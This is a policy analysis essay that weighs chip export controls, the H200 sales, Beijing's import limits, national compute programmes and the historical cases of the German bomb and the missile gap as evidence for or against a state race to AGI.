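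But ordinary rivalry explains the controls about as well as a race does. When the bureau tightened the rules a year later, it described the chips as critical for military advantage, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. Restrictions on factory equipment also take years to have their full effect, so they suit a long industrial contest better than a short race. Triolo puts the cost of the disruption to chip companies at hundreds of billions of dollars. Controls that expensive are a credible sign that Washington wanted to hold China back, but they don't show what it feared.

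The first rule covered only chips that were both fast and able to exchange data quickly, so Nvidia sold China the H800, which calculated as fast as the original but had slower connections. DeepSeek trained the model beneath R1 on H800s. In October 2023 the bureau changed the thresholds to cover such chips and extended the licence requirement to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. A government that thought AGI was close would have moved faster to close a gap that mattered so much for training.

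Nvidia then designed the H20 to comply with the new thresholds, but the Trump administration halted its sale in April 2025. Triolo says officials saw the H20 as the last hardware choke point, because models that reason at length and agents that carry out tasks depend on inference. That argument fits a race to AGI quite well, but it also fits a contest over adoption, since AI used in hospitals and factories also needs inference.

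Three months later the administration told Nvidia it could resume shipments, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) attributes the decision to personal lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who argued that America was better off if China depended on American chips. Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick said the aim was to sell enough that Chinese developers "get addicted to the American technology stack". Former officials from Trump's first term called the decision "a strategic misstep" in a letter of protest.

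Making a rival dependent on one's chips makes sense in a contest over markets, but much less sense if AGI is two or three years away, because the winner would have no reason to care who supplied China's chips afterwards.

### Selling the H200

In December 2025 Trump went much further and said that Nvidia could sell China the H200. The bureau put this into effect in January. It had previously denied licences for such chips by default, but now it reviewed applications case by case. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, exporters had to certify that America had enough supply, send the chips for independent testing in the United States, and check who their customers were and who could use the chips remotely. The most advanced chips, including Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, remained off limits.

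A racing government would want the supply condition, since it gives American developers priority. But officials were also in a hurry to approve sales. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people with knowledge of the matter who said that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, pressed his staff to speed up approvals.

Allowing H200 sales to China is the hardest of Washington's choices to reconcile with a race to AGI. Officials can't have thought the chip was useless for training, because a large enough cluster of H200s could train a model to match Grok 4. The sales could fit a coherent plan for a contest lasting ten or twenty years, in which America keeps its lead with better chips while cheap imports take customers from Huawei. But that plan would be reckless for a government that expects the first country to reach AGI to dominate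 all others.

Suppose that a racing government would approve sales like these 15% of the time and a government in an ordinary rivalry 50% of the time. An observer who started with a 20% estimate that the United States was racing would lower it to about 7%. These numbers are illustrative, as before, but it is hard to think of plausible ones that would raise the estimate.

Revenue is one alternative explanation for why the United States licensed the sales. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that Nvidia had to send the chips through the United States, where the government collected a 25% tariff. Nvidia's licensed sales to China came to $2.4 billion in its third quarter, so the tariff would have raised about $600 million if it applied to all of them. That is a trivial sum for the federal government, and nobody who believed that "whoever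 wins AI wins" would give up some of their advantage for it. Nvidia had much more to gain from the sales than the government did.

Minerals are probably a better explanation. In October 2025 China announced sweeping controls on exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need for magnets, motors and weapons. The two governments then agreed a trade truce, and the H200 decision followed within weeks. This timing suggests that Trump saw chips as one of several interests to weigh in a negotiation, though it doesn't prove that he traded them for minerals.

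### Washington's position in late 2026

The administration has since tightened the rules for Chinese companies operating abroad. In May 2026 it reminded exporters that they need licences to sell advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever those companies operate. Quartz (2026) connects the guidance to questions about whether Chinese firms had obtained chips through operations in countries such as Malaysia.

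On 16 November the US Commerce Department targeted rented computing power. Overseas data centres that serve companies in China and several other countries must now identify their end users, and exporters need new licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. The 132-page rule's stated purpose is to make it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to use American chips "to train advanced SI models" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

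Here "SI" is only the administration's new name for all AI, so the important word is "train". Officials said they wanted to prevent the training of advanced models, which they hadn't said as plainly when they were selling H200s. If a racing government has an 80% chance of issuing such a rule and other governments have a 50% chance, the observer's estimate rises from 7% to about 11%.

A scandal also explains the rule's timing. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides Chinese firms with computing power in Southeast Asia, is under investigation for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to China. Huang resigned the week before the rule came out, after scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Treasury secretary Scott Bessent had criticised the Commerce Department for acting late against the company.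 Trump suggested that Lutnick might have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said, "I understand both sides of it."

Inferring preferences from choices works best when one person is choosing. Here Lutnick was protecting a trade relationship, Bessent wanted faster action, Nvidia was lobbying for sales, and the House had passed a bill to control remote access, so the policy may not reflect anyone's view of AGI. But a president determined to win a race to AGI could have settled the argument, and Trump's sympathy for both sides suggests he did not think it urgent.

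The day after the rule, Nvidia said it was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, to China. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia's forecasts include no further sales of these chips to China. The US government had not withdrawn its permission, so the end of sales is stronger evidence of Nvidia's position than of the government's priorities.

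### Beijing's refusals

China's government had its own reasons to keep out Nvidia's chips. Phenomenal World reports that Lutnick's remark about addiction angered officials so much that they quickly told developers not to buy the H20. In China the word recalls the opium that Britain forced on the country with gunships in the nineteenth century. A few weeks later, by the same account, the internet regulator banned purchases of all Nvidia chips.

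Chinese officials also said they were worried about security. In the summer of 2025 they summoned Nvidia to explain whether its chips contained hidden tracking or shutdown functions, which the company denied. The suspicion had some basis, because American lawmakers were proposing to track exported chips. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) interprets the summons as both a bargaining tactic and part of a drive for self-sufficiency, and thinks the signal it sent mattered more than whether the suspicion was true.

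When Washington offered the much better H200, Beijing let in almost none for months. Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). That month, Chinese officials were considering letting Alibaba, ByteDance and others buy 200,000. *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (Zafar, 2026) reports that this was less than half of what Chinese companies had asked for.

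The first H200 chips, for ByteDance and Tencent, arrived in August under import licences that Beijing granted case by case. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that each company could buy up to about 100,000 chips under its American licence but had to keep most of them outside the mainland.

These restrictions meant giving up substantial computing power. The 200,000 chips that Beijing hesitated over would have been enough, in a single cluster, for a training run as large as Grok 4's. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek had said that money was not his problem: "Bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem" (IT Brief New Zealand reports the quotation second-hand, from a debate). He was complaining about US bans, but in 2026 the Chinese government was also keeping chips from developers like him.

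The rule about keeping chips abroad makes the refusal less complete than it looks. A Chinese company can train a model in Malaysia and use it at home, while Huawei and Cambricon keep their customers on the mainland. Beijing may therefore have wanted both advanced models and a domestic chip industry. DeepSeek was also on the shortlist for approval in July, as one would expect if officials wanted their best developers to have good hardware. Still, a quota slows developers wherever the chips are, and Washington can more easily cut off access to chips in foreign data centres.

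Long-run self-reliance explains most of this behaviour. Huawei loses a sale whenever a Chinese company buys an H200, and Chinese chipmakers need customers to improve. A government preparing for a much later race to AGI might also refuse the chips for this reason. Beijing's refusals are therefore strong evidence against a sprint to AGI, but only weak evidence against a plan to compete for it in the 2030s.

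Bargaining probably played a part too. A buyer who seems willing to walk away can ask for better terms, and Beijing's gradual relaxation during the summer would fit that approach. But it would be strange for officials to bargain this way if they thought that losing a few months of training could determine which country dominates this century.

### Smuggling

Chinese companies have also obtained chips that Washington never approved for sale to them. A U.S. House committee concluded that DeepSeek had bought restricted Nvidia chips through intermediaries in Singapore, and Phenomenal World estimates the black market at $1 billion. The Megaspeed case could be larger. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals between the company and Nvidia, though only some of those chips may have gone to China. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, cites a chip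 mark-up of $2.8 million to explain why buyers take the risk.

Such prices suggest that legal supply falls far short of demand. But companies competing for customers would pay that much whether or not their government cared about AGI, so smuggling is better evidence about Chinese companies than about the Chinese state. American and Singaporean investigators are pursuing the Megaspeed case, but they have made little public about what Beijing ordered, allowed or ignored.

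Beijing regards American export law as illegitimate and had little reason to enforce it. Once it began limiting chip imports itself, it had a reason to police smuggling, because smuggled chips, like legal imports, take customers from Huawei. Seizing them at customs would put self-reliance ahead of speed, whereas secretly buying them for one favoured developer would be consistent with racing.

### How Beijing reads the controls

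Chinese officials publicly describe the controls as an attack on their economy, and none of the statements cited here mentions AGI. The day after the November rule, a foreign ministry spokesman called it "typical economic coercion" and accused America of suppressing China's high-tech industries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry promised countermeasures if Washington persisted. It had complained about the May guidance in very similar terms, according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026).

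A ministry can say this whatever it believes, and one that thought America was trying to deny China AGI might well use the same language. Triolo believes officials in Beijing know the American argument about decisive strategic advantage but probably haven't thought through its implications. He is a well-informed outsider, and he offers this as his own judgement without documenting it.

Two days after the rule came out, Xi gave Trump a rare welcome at the airport in Shenzhen. *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (China Money Network, 2026) reports the view of Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, that officials in Beijing blame the latest curbs on divisions within the US administration and so want to protect Xi's relationship with Trump. She added that it was very important for China to stop the "spiral of additional export controls". Beijing also had leverage,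 because its suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to America was due to expire later that month. Xi was treating the chip controls as a serious trade dispute that he could manage through Trump.

### What the controls changed

China was trying to make its own chips long before October 2022, so the controls did not start its push for self-reliance. The table separates the older policies from what has changed since.

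| Chinese policy | Before October 2022 | Since then | Did the controls contribute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the world in AI by 2030 | A goal since 2017 | Still a goal | No |
| State investment in chips | Big Fund rounds of about 139 and 204 billion yuan | A third round of about 344 billion yuan, in 2024 | Probably |
| Purchases of Nvidia chips | No general restriction by Beijing | Purchase bans, then import licences | Very probably |
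| Exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to America | No ban | A ban in December 2024, later suspended | Almost certainly |
| A national AGI programme | No public evidence | No public evidence | No change to explain |

The link is clearest for minerals. Beijing announced its ban in December 2024, the day after Washington blacklisted many Chinese chip companies and restricted more equipment. *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes such exchanges as a "snowball effect".

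The Big Fund is harder to interpret. Its second round was 47% larger than its first, and its third was 69% larger than its second, so investment grew faster after the controls but had already been growing quickly. The United States had also cut Huawei off from many of its suppliers in 2019, before the controls, and that may have influenced both later rounds.

Beijing's treatment of Nvidia is the best evidence that the controls changed policy. Chinese officials could have limited purchases at any time after 2017 if they had wanted only to replace foreign chips as soon as possible, but they let companies keep buying. They intervened in 2025, after Washington had banned one chip after another and then stopped and restarted sales of the H20 within three months, which gave China good reason not to rely on American suppliers. The controls were probably not the only cause. Lutnick's remark and the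 worries about hidden functions may have affected the timing, and Huawei's chips had by then improved enough to make a ban bearable.

The controls also gave Chinese developers a reason to use computing power more efficiently, but their effect on DeepSeek is hard to establish. According to Phenomenal World, either DeepSeek did without the best American chips, in which case the controls did not stop it, or it got them illegally, in which case the controls failed to block them. This leaves out the possibility that DeepSeek would have built something better with unrestricted access. Liang's complaint suggests that he thought so.

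## Programmes in Europe, the Gulf and other countries

Many other governments want advanced chips, and commentators often count them in the race. Carchidi and Soliman (2024), in *The Role of the Middle East in the US-China Race*, write that several Middle Eastern states "have entered the global AI race". But they use "race" to mean states' efforts to lead in managing everything about AI, from basic research to sales, weapons and diplomacy. A country could do well at that without trying to build AGI.

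Sovereignty is a simpler explanation for most of these programmes. Governments want AI that runs on computers they control, under their own laws, so that nobody abroad can cut them off. AI Frontiers points out that middle powers such as Japan, India and much of Europe control neither the leading chips nor the best models, so their access depends on American and Chinese policy. After the White House restricted access to new American models in 2026, even a government that thought AGI was impossible had reason to worry about being cut off.

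| Programme | Headline figure | Public money behind it | Who owns the computers | Is training a frontier model an aim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU gigafactories | €30 billion | About €1 billion from the EU, which member states must match | Mostly industry-led consortia | Yes |
| UAE–US campus | 5 gigawatts | No full public accounts | A consortium led by G42, an Abu Dhabi company | Mainly for American tenants |
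| Saudi Arabia's Humain | Several hundred thousand chips over five years | No full public accounts | Humain, which the state's investment fund set up | Its own models are mostly for Arabic |
| United Kingdom | Twenty times more public AI computing by 2030 | £225 million for one supercomputer, up to £750 million for another | Publicly funded universities | Only indirectly |
| South Korea | 260,000 Nvidia chips | 10.1 trillion won (about $7 billion) requested for 2026 | The government and large companies | Yes, at 95% of the leaders' performance |
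| Russia | 31 billion roubles (about $420 million) for 2021–24 | Most of it | Mainly Yandex and state-controlled Sberbank | "Strong AI" is a research goal |

### The European Union's gigafactories

The EU has the best public records and one of the most explicit ambitions. In July 2026 the European Commission opened bidding for up to seven "gigafactories", which are very large AI data centres. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026) reports that they are meant to let Europe train frontier models without depending on the United States. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (Council of the European Union, 2026) says the next frontier models are expected to bring a leap "towards AI capable of tackling highly complex and diverse tasks", which comes close to describing AGI.

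Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) lists four planned sites with at least 75,000 advanced chips each and three with at least 100,000 each, for a total of at least 600,000. If the EU could make that many H200 chips work together, it could repeat the training of xAI's Grok 4 in less than a month.

Most of the money for the EU's AI gigafactories has not been committed. The Commission was still citing a total of €30 billion in late November, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026). About €20 billion would come from private investors, and the EU and its member states would split the other €10 billion. According to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), the EU has committed only €1 billion of its €5 billion share, and the rest depends on a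 post-2027 budget that member states have not yet adopted. If member states match the first billion, the public commitment will be €2 billion, or 7% of the €30 billion total. By comparison, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend €1 billion on AI about every 15 hours in 2026.

Even that €2 billion is a promise by the EU and the member states to buy computing time once the sites are running, so the builders have to raise the money for construction first. Nobody has won a contract yet, so the programme is still below "obligation" on the ladder of evidence.

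The rules on ownership are even harder to reconcile with a bid for AGI, because they spread computing time among many users, and an AGI programme would concentrate it. The EU may contribute up to 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment and gets computing time in proportion. At a site with 100,000 chips, that is equivalent to at most 17,000 chips, which officials must share among researchers, small companies and public bodies. Member states get time on the same terms, and the consortium can sell the rest. The consortium runs the site, but a public board can veto some deals with foreign users and any significant change in the site's strategic purpose.

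Europe has also been slow. The Commission opened bidding for AI gigafactories two months late, according to Stan (2026), *China's AI industry is moving from models to agents*. EuroHPC JU, which runs Europe's shared supercomputers, then moved one of the two deadlines from December to February 2027 so that member states could finish their budget procedures (*Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia*, 2026). These delays show that Europeans aren't treating AI as an emergency, but not that they are indifferent to it, because a union of 27 governments is slow even on matters it cares about.

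The EU's one direct attempt at a frontier model is more informative. In February 2026 the Commission announced a competition to train a model that would outperform the best existing systems on a range of tasks. According to the European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026), the winner gets up to 2.5% of the shared supercomputers' capacity for a year, equivalent to all of it for nine days. In June the Commission chose a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn. The European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026) describes an open model covering all 24 official EU languages. Covering languages such as Maltese and Estonian is very important for independence but would hardly help the EU reach AGI first. Because the model will be open, American and Chinese developers will also be able to download it.

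Germany's innovation agency, SPRIND, comes closer to wanting to be first. Its *Ten Teams Selected for Next Frontier AI* (2026) calls for European labs that "do not just catch up, but break new ground". SPRIND is backing ten teams for two years, which is a sensible way to look for a new method but far from a crash programme.

Sovereignty doesn't fully explain the gigafactories either. The Commission has signed letters of intent with the American chip companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm. Economía Digital's *Bruselas abre las gigafactorías de IA a países de fuera* (2026) reports that American, British, Japanese and Indian companies may take part. Open Future adds that the big American cloud companies may be early customers, and that the services they run there may be exempt from the sites' sovereignty conditions. A better description is "managed dependency", the term Späth uses in *The Great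 AI Game* (2026) for nearly every country outside the United States and China. Such a country can't control every layer of AI, so it chooses whom to depend on and bargains over the terms.

Race language is useful to the Commission, which needs member states to approve billions in missing funding. When the Commission opened the bidding, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, called this scale of computing power "a strategic necessity for Europe as AI development accelerates", according to McNeil (2026), in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*. France, which was offering its own money, gave a more modest reason. It promised to order €100 million of computing for its public services, including research and hospitals, according to Agence Europe.

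### The Gulf states

Measured by electricity, the United Arab Emirates has the strongest claim to be racing of any country in the table. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, about two-thirds of the power Berg and Ho thought an American AGI programme would need. At full size, the campus could use the equivalent of a quarter of the country's current electricity demand, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*. In December 2026, Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*, reported that the first two buildings were complete, with a combined 200 megawatts, or 4% of the planned capacity.

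The campus would do more for American developers than for an Emirati AGI project. G42 is building its first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. The chips need American export licences, so Washington could stop the supply if the Emirates tried to overtake the United States. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, presents AI services as a possible export business, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*.

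Gulf investors are also buying stakes in foreign companies that are trying to build AGI. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, reports that funds in the region were discussing joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion for OpenAI. A shareholder would profit if OpenAI reached AGI and might get early access to it, but would not control it. Abu Dhabi also funds its own models. Its Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon 180B in 2023, but training it took less than 1% of the computation that xAI used for Grok 4 two years later.

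War has since complicated the plan. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026, after Iran named the campus as a target, the Emirates were replacing it with a network of smaller, hardened sites. Splitting the campus harms large training runs, but a government might accept that to protect either a business or a military asset, so the decision is weak evidence of whether the Emirates are pursuing AGI.

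Saudi Arabia created Humain in May 2025 under its sovereign wealth fund. Humain's chief executive has said he wants it to be the world's third-largest AI provider, behind the United States and China. Someone who expected the first country to reach AGI to dominate the rest would not aim for third place. Carchidi and Soliman describe the Saudis and Emiratis as each seeking an advantage in their region, and that rivalry explains their spending well. Neither country's funds publish accounts detailed enough to separate promises from payments, which weakens the Gulf evidence.

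### Britain and South Korea

Britain shows why announcements are weak evidence of a race. In August 2024 a new Labour government dropped £1.3 billion of computing projects, including an £800 million supercomputer in Edinburgh, saying its predecessors had announced them without funding them. It revived the Edinburgh project in June 2025, with up to £750 million. A country racing toward advanced AI is unlikely to have gone ten months without a plan for its biggest computer.

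The British government's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 proposed a unit to maximise the country's stake in frontier AI, and ministers allocated it up to £500 million. Britain could gain such a stake through shares in a promising company or a place in the supply chain, without necessarily building frontier models itself. Its main AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips and serves researchers across the country. Britain is better known for its AI Security Institute, which tests other countries' frontier models for dangers.

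South Korea is a harder case. President Lee Jae-myung asked the National Assembly for 10.1 trillion won for AI in 2026, triple the previous year's sum. That is nearly 0.4% of the country's output, about the same share of US output that Apollo took at its peak. While presenting the budget, Lee told the Assembly that in the age of AI, a country that is one day late falls a generation behind. This is a clear example of a leader using race language to win money at home.

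Unlike Putin, whose remark is discussed below, Lee requested funding for what he proposed. But he meant to spend it on many things, including training workers and bringing AI into factories and public services. His government also chose five teams to build Korean foundation models and set them a target of at least 95% of the performance of the world's best. Because a team could meet that target and still be behind, it suits a country that wants a dependable model of its own better than one that wants to reach AGI first. South Korea also shows the limits of measuring effort by share of output. A frontier training run costs the same in a small economy as in a large one, and $7 billion is only about 6% of Berg and Ho's benchmark for an American Manhattan Project.

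### Testing Putin's remark

In September 2017 Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever became the leader in AI would be "the ruler of the world". People still quote this as evidence that states are racing. The remark is unusually easy to test against Russia's actions since then, because Putin has had the power to act on it for nine years.

If Putin meant this literally, Russia should have spent on AI as it does on other things its leaders consider vital. The national AI strategy he signed in 2019 included "strong" AI, able to solve varied problems as people do, as a goal for basic research. The federal project that followed had about 31 billion roubles for 2021–24, some of it from companies. That is around $105 million a year, less than 0.01% of Russia's output. For 2025, Russia budgeted 13.5 trillion roubles for defence, some 1,700 times the AI project's average annual funding.

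Russia had just as little computing power. Its most powerful publicly ranked supercomputer in late 2021, Chervonenkis, belonged to the internet company Yandex and had 1,592 Nvidia A100 chips. One of the EU's larger gigafactories would have more than sixty times as many chips, and better ones.

Sanctions can't explain this, because Russia could buy such chips legally until 2022. Some military AI spending is surely secret, and Russia has invested heavily in drones since it invaded Ukraine, but competing in drones is different from competing in advanced AI. Putin may have believed what he said but thought Russia had no chance of leading, or he may just have been trying to interest students in science. In the same talk he said that nobody should have a monopoly on AI and that Russia would share its knowledge, but people who quote him usually leave this out. By November 2025 he was calling for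 Russian generative models on grounds of sovereignty.

Putin's remark was therefore almost useless as evidence of what Russia would do. President Trump's statement that "whoever wins AI wins" is nearly identical, and deserves about as little weight until a budget follows it.

### Telling sovereignty from a bid for AGI

A government that wants independence may buy the same chips as one that wants AGI, so chip purchases alone don't show which goal it has. The two would respond differently, though, when someone else publishes a good model. Späth observes that open models have repeatedly come close to the frontier within months, which lets a country get AI good enough for its strategic needs without training a frontier model. A government seeking sovereignty can meet its goal by running such a model on its own machines, while one seeking AGI first would have to keep spending, because a model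 that everyone can download gives it no lead.

The other good test, as in China, is who gets the chips. All the programmes in this section with published rules share their chips among many users, as a sovereignty programme must. If the EU gave one team sole use of its largest gigafactory for six months and kept the resulting model secret, sovereignty would no longer be a convincing explanation. This could happen in about 2028 at the earliest, when the first sites are due to open.

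Späth thinks most governments misunderstand their position and are preparing for a frontier contest they cannot win. Their spending suggests that they understand their position better than one would think from their speeches.

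## Earlier rivalries in which governments misjudged each other

Lovely was right to compare the USCC's report with the missile gap, one of the cases in which a government raced against a rival that was doing much less than feared. But governments have also missed large programmes, so the historical record only partly supports the sceptics.

### The German atomic bomb

The Allies had good reasons to fear a German bomb. HistoryNet recounts that German physicists made the discovery that started the field and began research on uranium two years before the Americans. Germany also quickly rebuilt a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, a liquid used in some reactors, after Allied commandos and bombers damaged it. Werner Heisenberg, a Nobel laureate, was working for the Nazis. These facts were true, but a country doing reactor research with little hope of a bomb would have looked much the same.

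The Germans had concluded by late 1942 that an attempt to build a bomb would probably fail, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*. They continued their research but never built plants like those at Oak Ridge and Hanford. The Americans started building on an industrial scale at about the same time, after General Groves took charge of the Manhattan Project in September 1942.

American officials did not know this. Houghton writes that they believed the German project was well ahead of theirs. British intelligence concluded by early 1944 that Germany was doing no large-scale work, but Groves wanted firmer evidence. He had already created the Alsos mission. The Nuclear Museum's *Alsos Mission* (2014) describes how the mission's teams followed the advancing armies through Europe and captured scientists, uranium ore and thousands of documents.

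Allied troops entered Strasbourg, where the Nazis had given several leading physicists university posts, in November 1944. Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of the Alsos mission, searched the physicists' papers there and found proof that Germany had no bomb and was far behind even in reactor research. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes his later comment that he discovered this eight months before the first American test. He also thought the mission succeeded only because it reached such places before anyone could remove or alter the evidence.

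The Manhattan Project went on anyway. Goudsmit recalled telling an officer it was wonderful that America would not need to use its bomb. The officer replied that if the country had such a weapon, it would use it. The project's leaders had been considering Japan as a target since May 1943, when the committee overseeing the project discussed dropping the first bomb on the Japanese fleet. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill privately agreed that they might use it against Japan. By November the government had built most of the plants and was waiting for them to produce fuel.

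The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos when he learned that the Germans had given up on building a bomb, but almost everyone else stayed. Rotblat later said that Groves had told him in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. If he remembered correctly, fear of Germany was no longer Groves's main reason for the project months before anyone showed that the fear was unfounded.

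Hardly anyone had exaggerated the danger for gain, so an honest mistake can evidently start a race just as deliberate exaggeration can. The refugee scientists who raised the alarm in 1939 had fled the Nazis and were frightened of them. Groves did get money and priority for scarce materials, but the project was secret, so no politician could campaign on it and no company could advertise with it.

The Germans made the opposite mistake and underestimated their rivals. Werner Heisenberg, a leading physicist in the German nuclear program, was a prisoner in England when his captors told him about the atomic bombing of Hiroshima, and at first he refused to believe it.

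### The missile gap

The missile gap also began with real achievements. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket able to carry a nuclear warhead to America, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. Before the year ended, American intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union would have 500 operational ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year sooner if it ran a crash programme.

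The estimate of 500 Soviet missiles had almost no evidence behind it. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* (Bird and Bird), a CIA collection of declassified studies, reprints a chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan that traces the number to an earlier scare about bombers. Air Force analysts had assumed that Soviet leaders wanted to be able to destroy a long list of American targets, and calculated that this would take about 500 bombers. CIA economists noticed that the tail numbers on Soviet bombers ran from 10 to 14 and from 20 to 24, with none in between, so the factory was making planes in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed. After Sputnik the agencies dropped the bomber forecast, but the Air Force kept the figure of 500 and applied it to missiles.

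The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake. In February 1959 he announced that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs, and the CIA accepted this as fact in a paper that June. Khrushchev was exaggerating a programme he barely had, whereas analysts who worry about unverified government claims usually imagine a rival hiding its programme.

Soviet missile tests were better evidence than the forecast of hundreds of Soviet ICBMs. By the summer of 1958 the CIA had counted only six ICBM launches. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at Convair, which made America's Atlas missile, knew that a missile needed about twenty tests before anyone could rely on it. Six tests could not support a force of hundreds, but Lanphier trusted the forecast and decided that the CIA must be missing launches. The CIA looked for them, found none, and slowly concluded that the forecast was wrong.

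In February 1960 the agencies issued a new National Intelligence Estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*. The table compares its forecasts with CIA analysts' later figures for how many launchers the Soviets had, which come from a study that Bird and Bird also reprint.

| Date | Actual launchers | Air Force forecast | Main forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
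| Mid-1961 | 4 | 185 | 140–200 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 385 | 250–350 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 640 | 350–450 |

The main forecast for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. Even that was a cautious forecast, because the agencies had already decided that the Soviet programme was not a crash effort.

Each service's forecast of Soviet missiles suited its budget interests. The Air Force wanted several thousand missiles of its own and gave the highest numbers. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest, which turned out to be the most accurate. Few people in the CIA or the Air Force took the low numbers seriously, partly because the motive was so obvious and partly because the Navy's intelligence chief had refused for years to believe that the Soviets had tested an atomic bomb.

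Politicians and companies gained too. Convair stood to sell more missiles if the threat was large. Lanphier took his claims to Senator Stuart Symington, a Democrat preparing to run for president, who used the gap to attack President Eisenhower. Eisenhower doubted it existed, partly because he had asked an aide to find out what had become of the missing bombers. But he could not publicly explain all his reasons, because some relied on intelligence from secret U-2 spy flights.

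Secrecy also misled experts. Analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, tested whether their conclusions would hold if the Soviets had only 150 or 250 missiles. They meant this range to be cautious, but it missed the true number. They had received only the Air Force's figures and did not know that some agencies were predicting 50.

The hardest task was to prove that the Soviets did not have a large missile force. CIA analysts estimated that a force of 500 missiles would need up to 500,000 construction workers, who would be very difficult to hide. By April 1960 an interagency group had checked about 95 suspected launch sites and confirmed only one, the known test range. But the U-2 had not photographed most of the Soviet Union, so people who believed in the missiles could say they were elsewhere. George Keegan, an intelligence officer at the Air Force's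 bomber command, argued in briefings that the Soviets had hidden them in barns and medieval monasteries, which could explain any failure to find them.

Satellites settled the question of how many long-range missile launchers the Soviet Union had. In August 1960 the first successful mission of the secret Corona programme brought back more usable photographs of the country than all 24 U-2 flights combined. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for America and Britain, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. On 6 September a memorandum published by the U.S. State Department described the current estimate of 50 to 100 launchers as "probably too high". Two weeks later a National Intelligence Estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), cut it to between 10 and 25. The Air Force dissented, putting the number at about 50.

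The September estimate claimed good coverage of only a little more than half of the areas where the Soviets were most likely to put ICBMs, but that was enough to rule out a large force. The analysts assumed that the Soviets would group their launchers in complexes of eight, so 200 launchers would need 25 complexes. If each complex had an even chance of being in the uncovered half, the chance of missing all 25 would be (½)²⁵, or about one in 34 million. The coverage was poor evidence against a small deployment, because a single complex would have an even chance of escaping notice.

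With better information, the analysts also made better forecasts. They expected 75 to 125 launchers in mid-1963, and the Soviets had 91.

The same photographs showed that the Soviets had 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within reach of NATO countries in Europe. Americans had been right that Soviet industry was building missiles on a large scale, but wrong about what the missiles were for. Someone today might similarly mistake a Chinese factory automation programme for a bid for AGI.

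By September 1961 the American build-up was well under way. After Sputnik the government had started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. American plans from 1957 already called for 65 Atlas missiles by 1961, while the Soviets had only four launchers in the summer of that year. Bird and Bird conclude that America was ahead in missiles by 1961 at the latest, and probably by 1959.

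John F. Kennedy had campaigned on the missile gap in 1960. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in February 1961 that it did not exist, but in March Kennedy asked Congress to speed up production of new missiles. The September estimate helped officials reorganise their spending, and the Air Force never got its several thousand ICBMs. But by 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos and 41 missile submarines. The Soviet Union then built the huge force that Americans had once imagined, and overtook the United States in ICBMs in about 1970.

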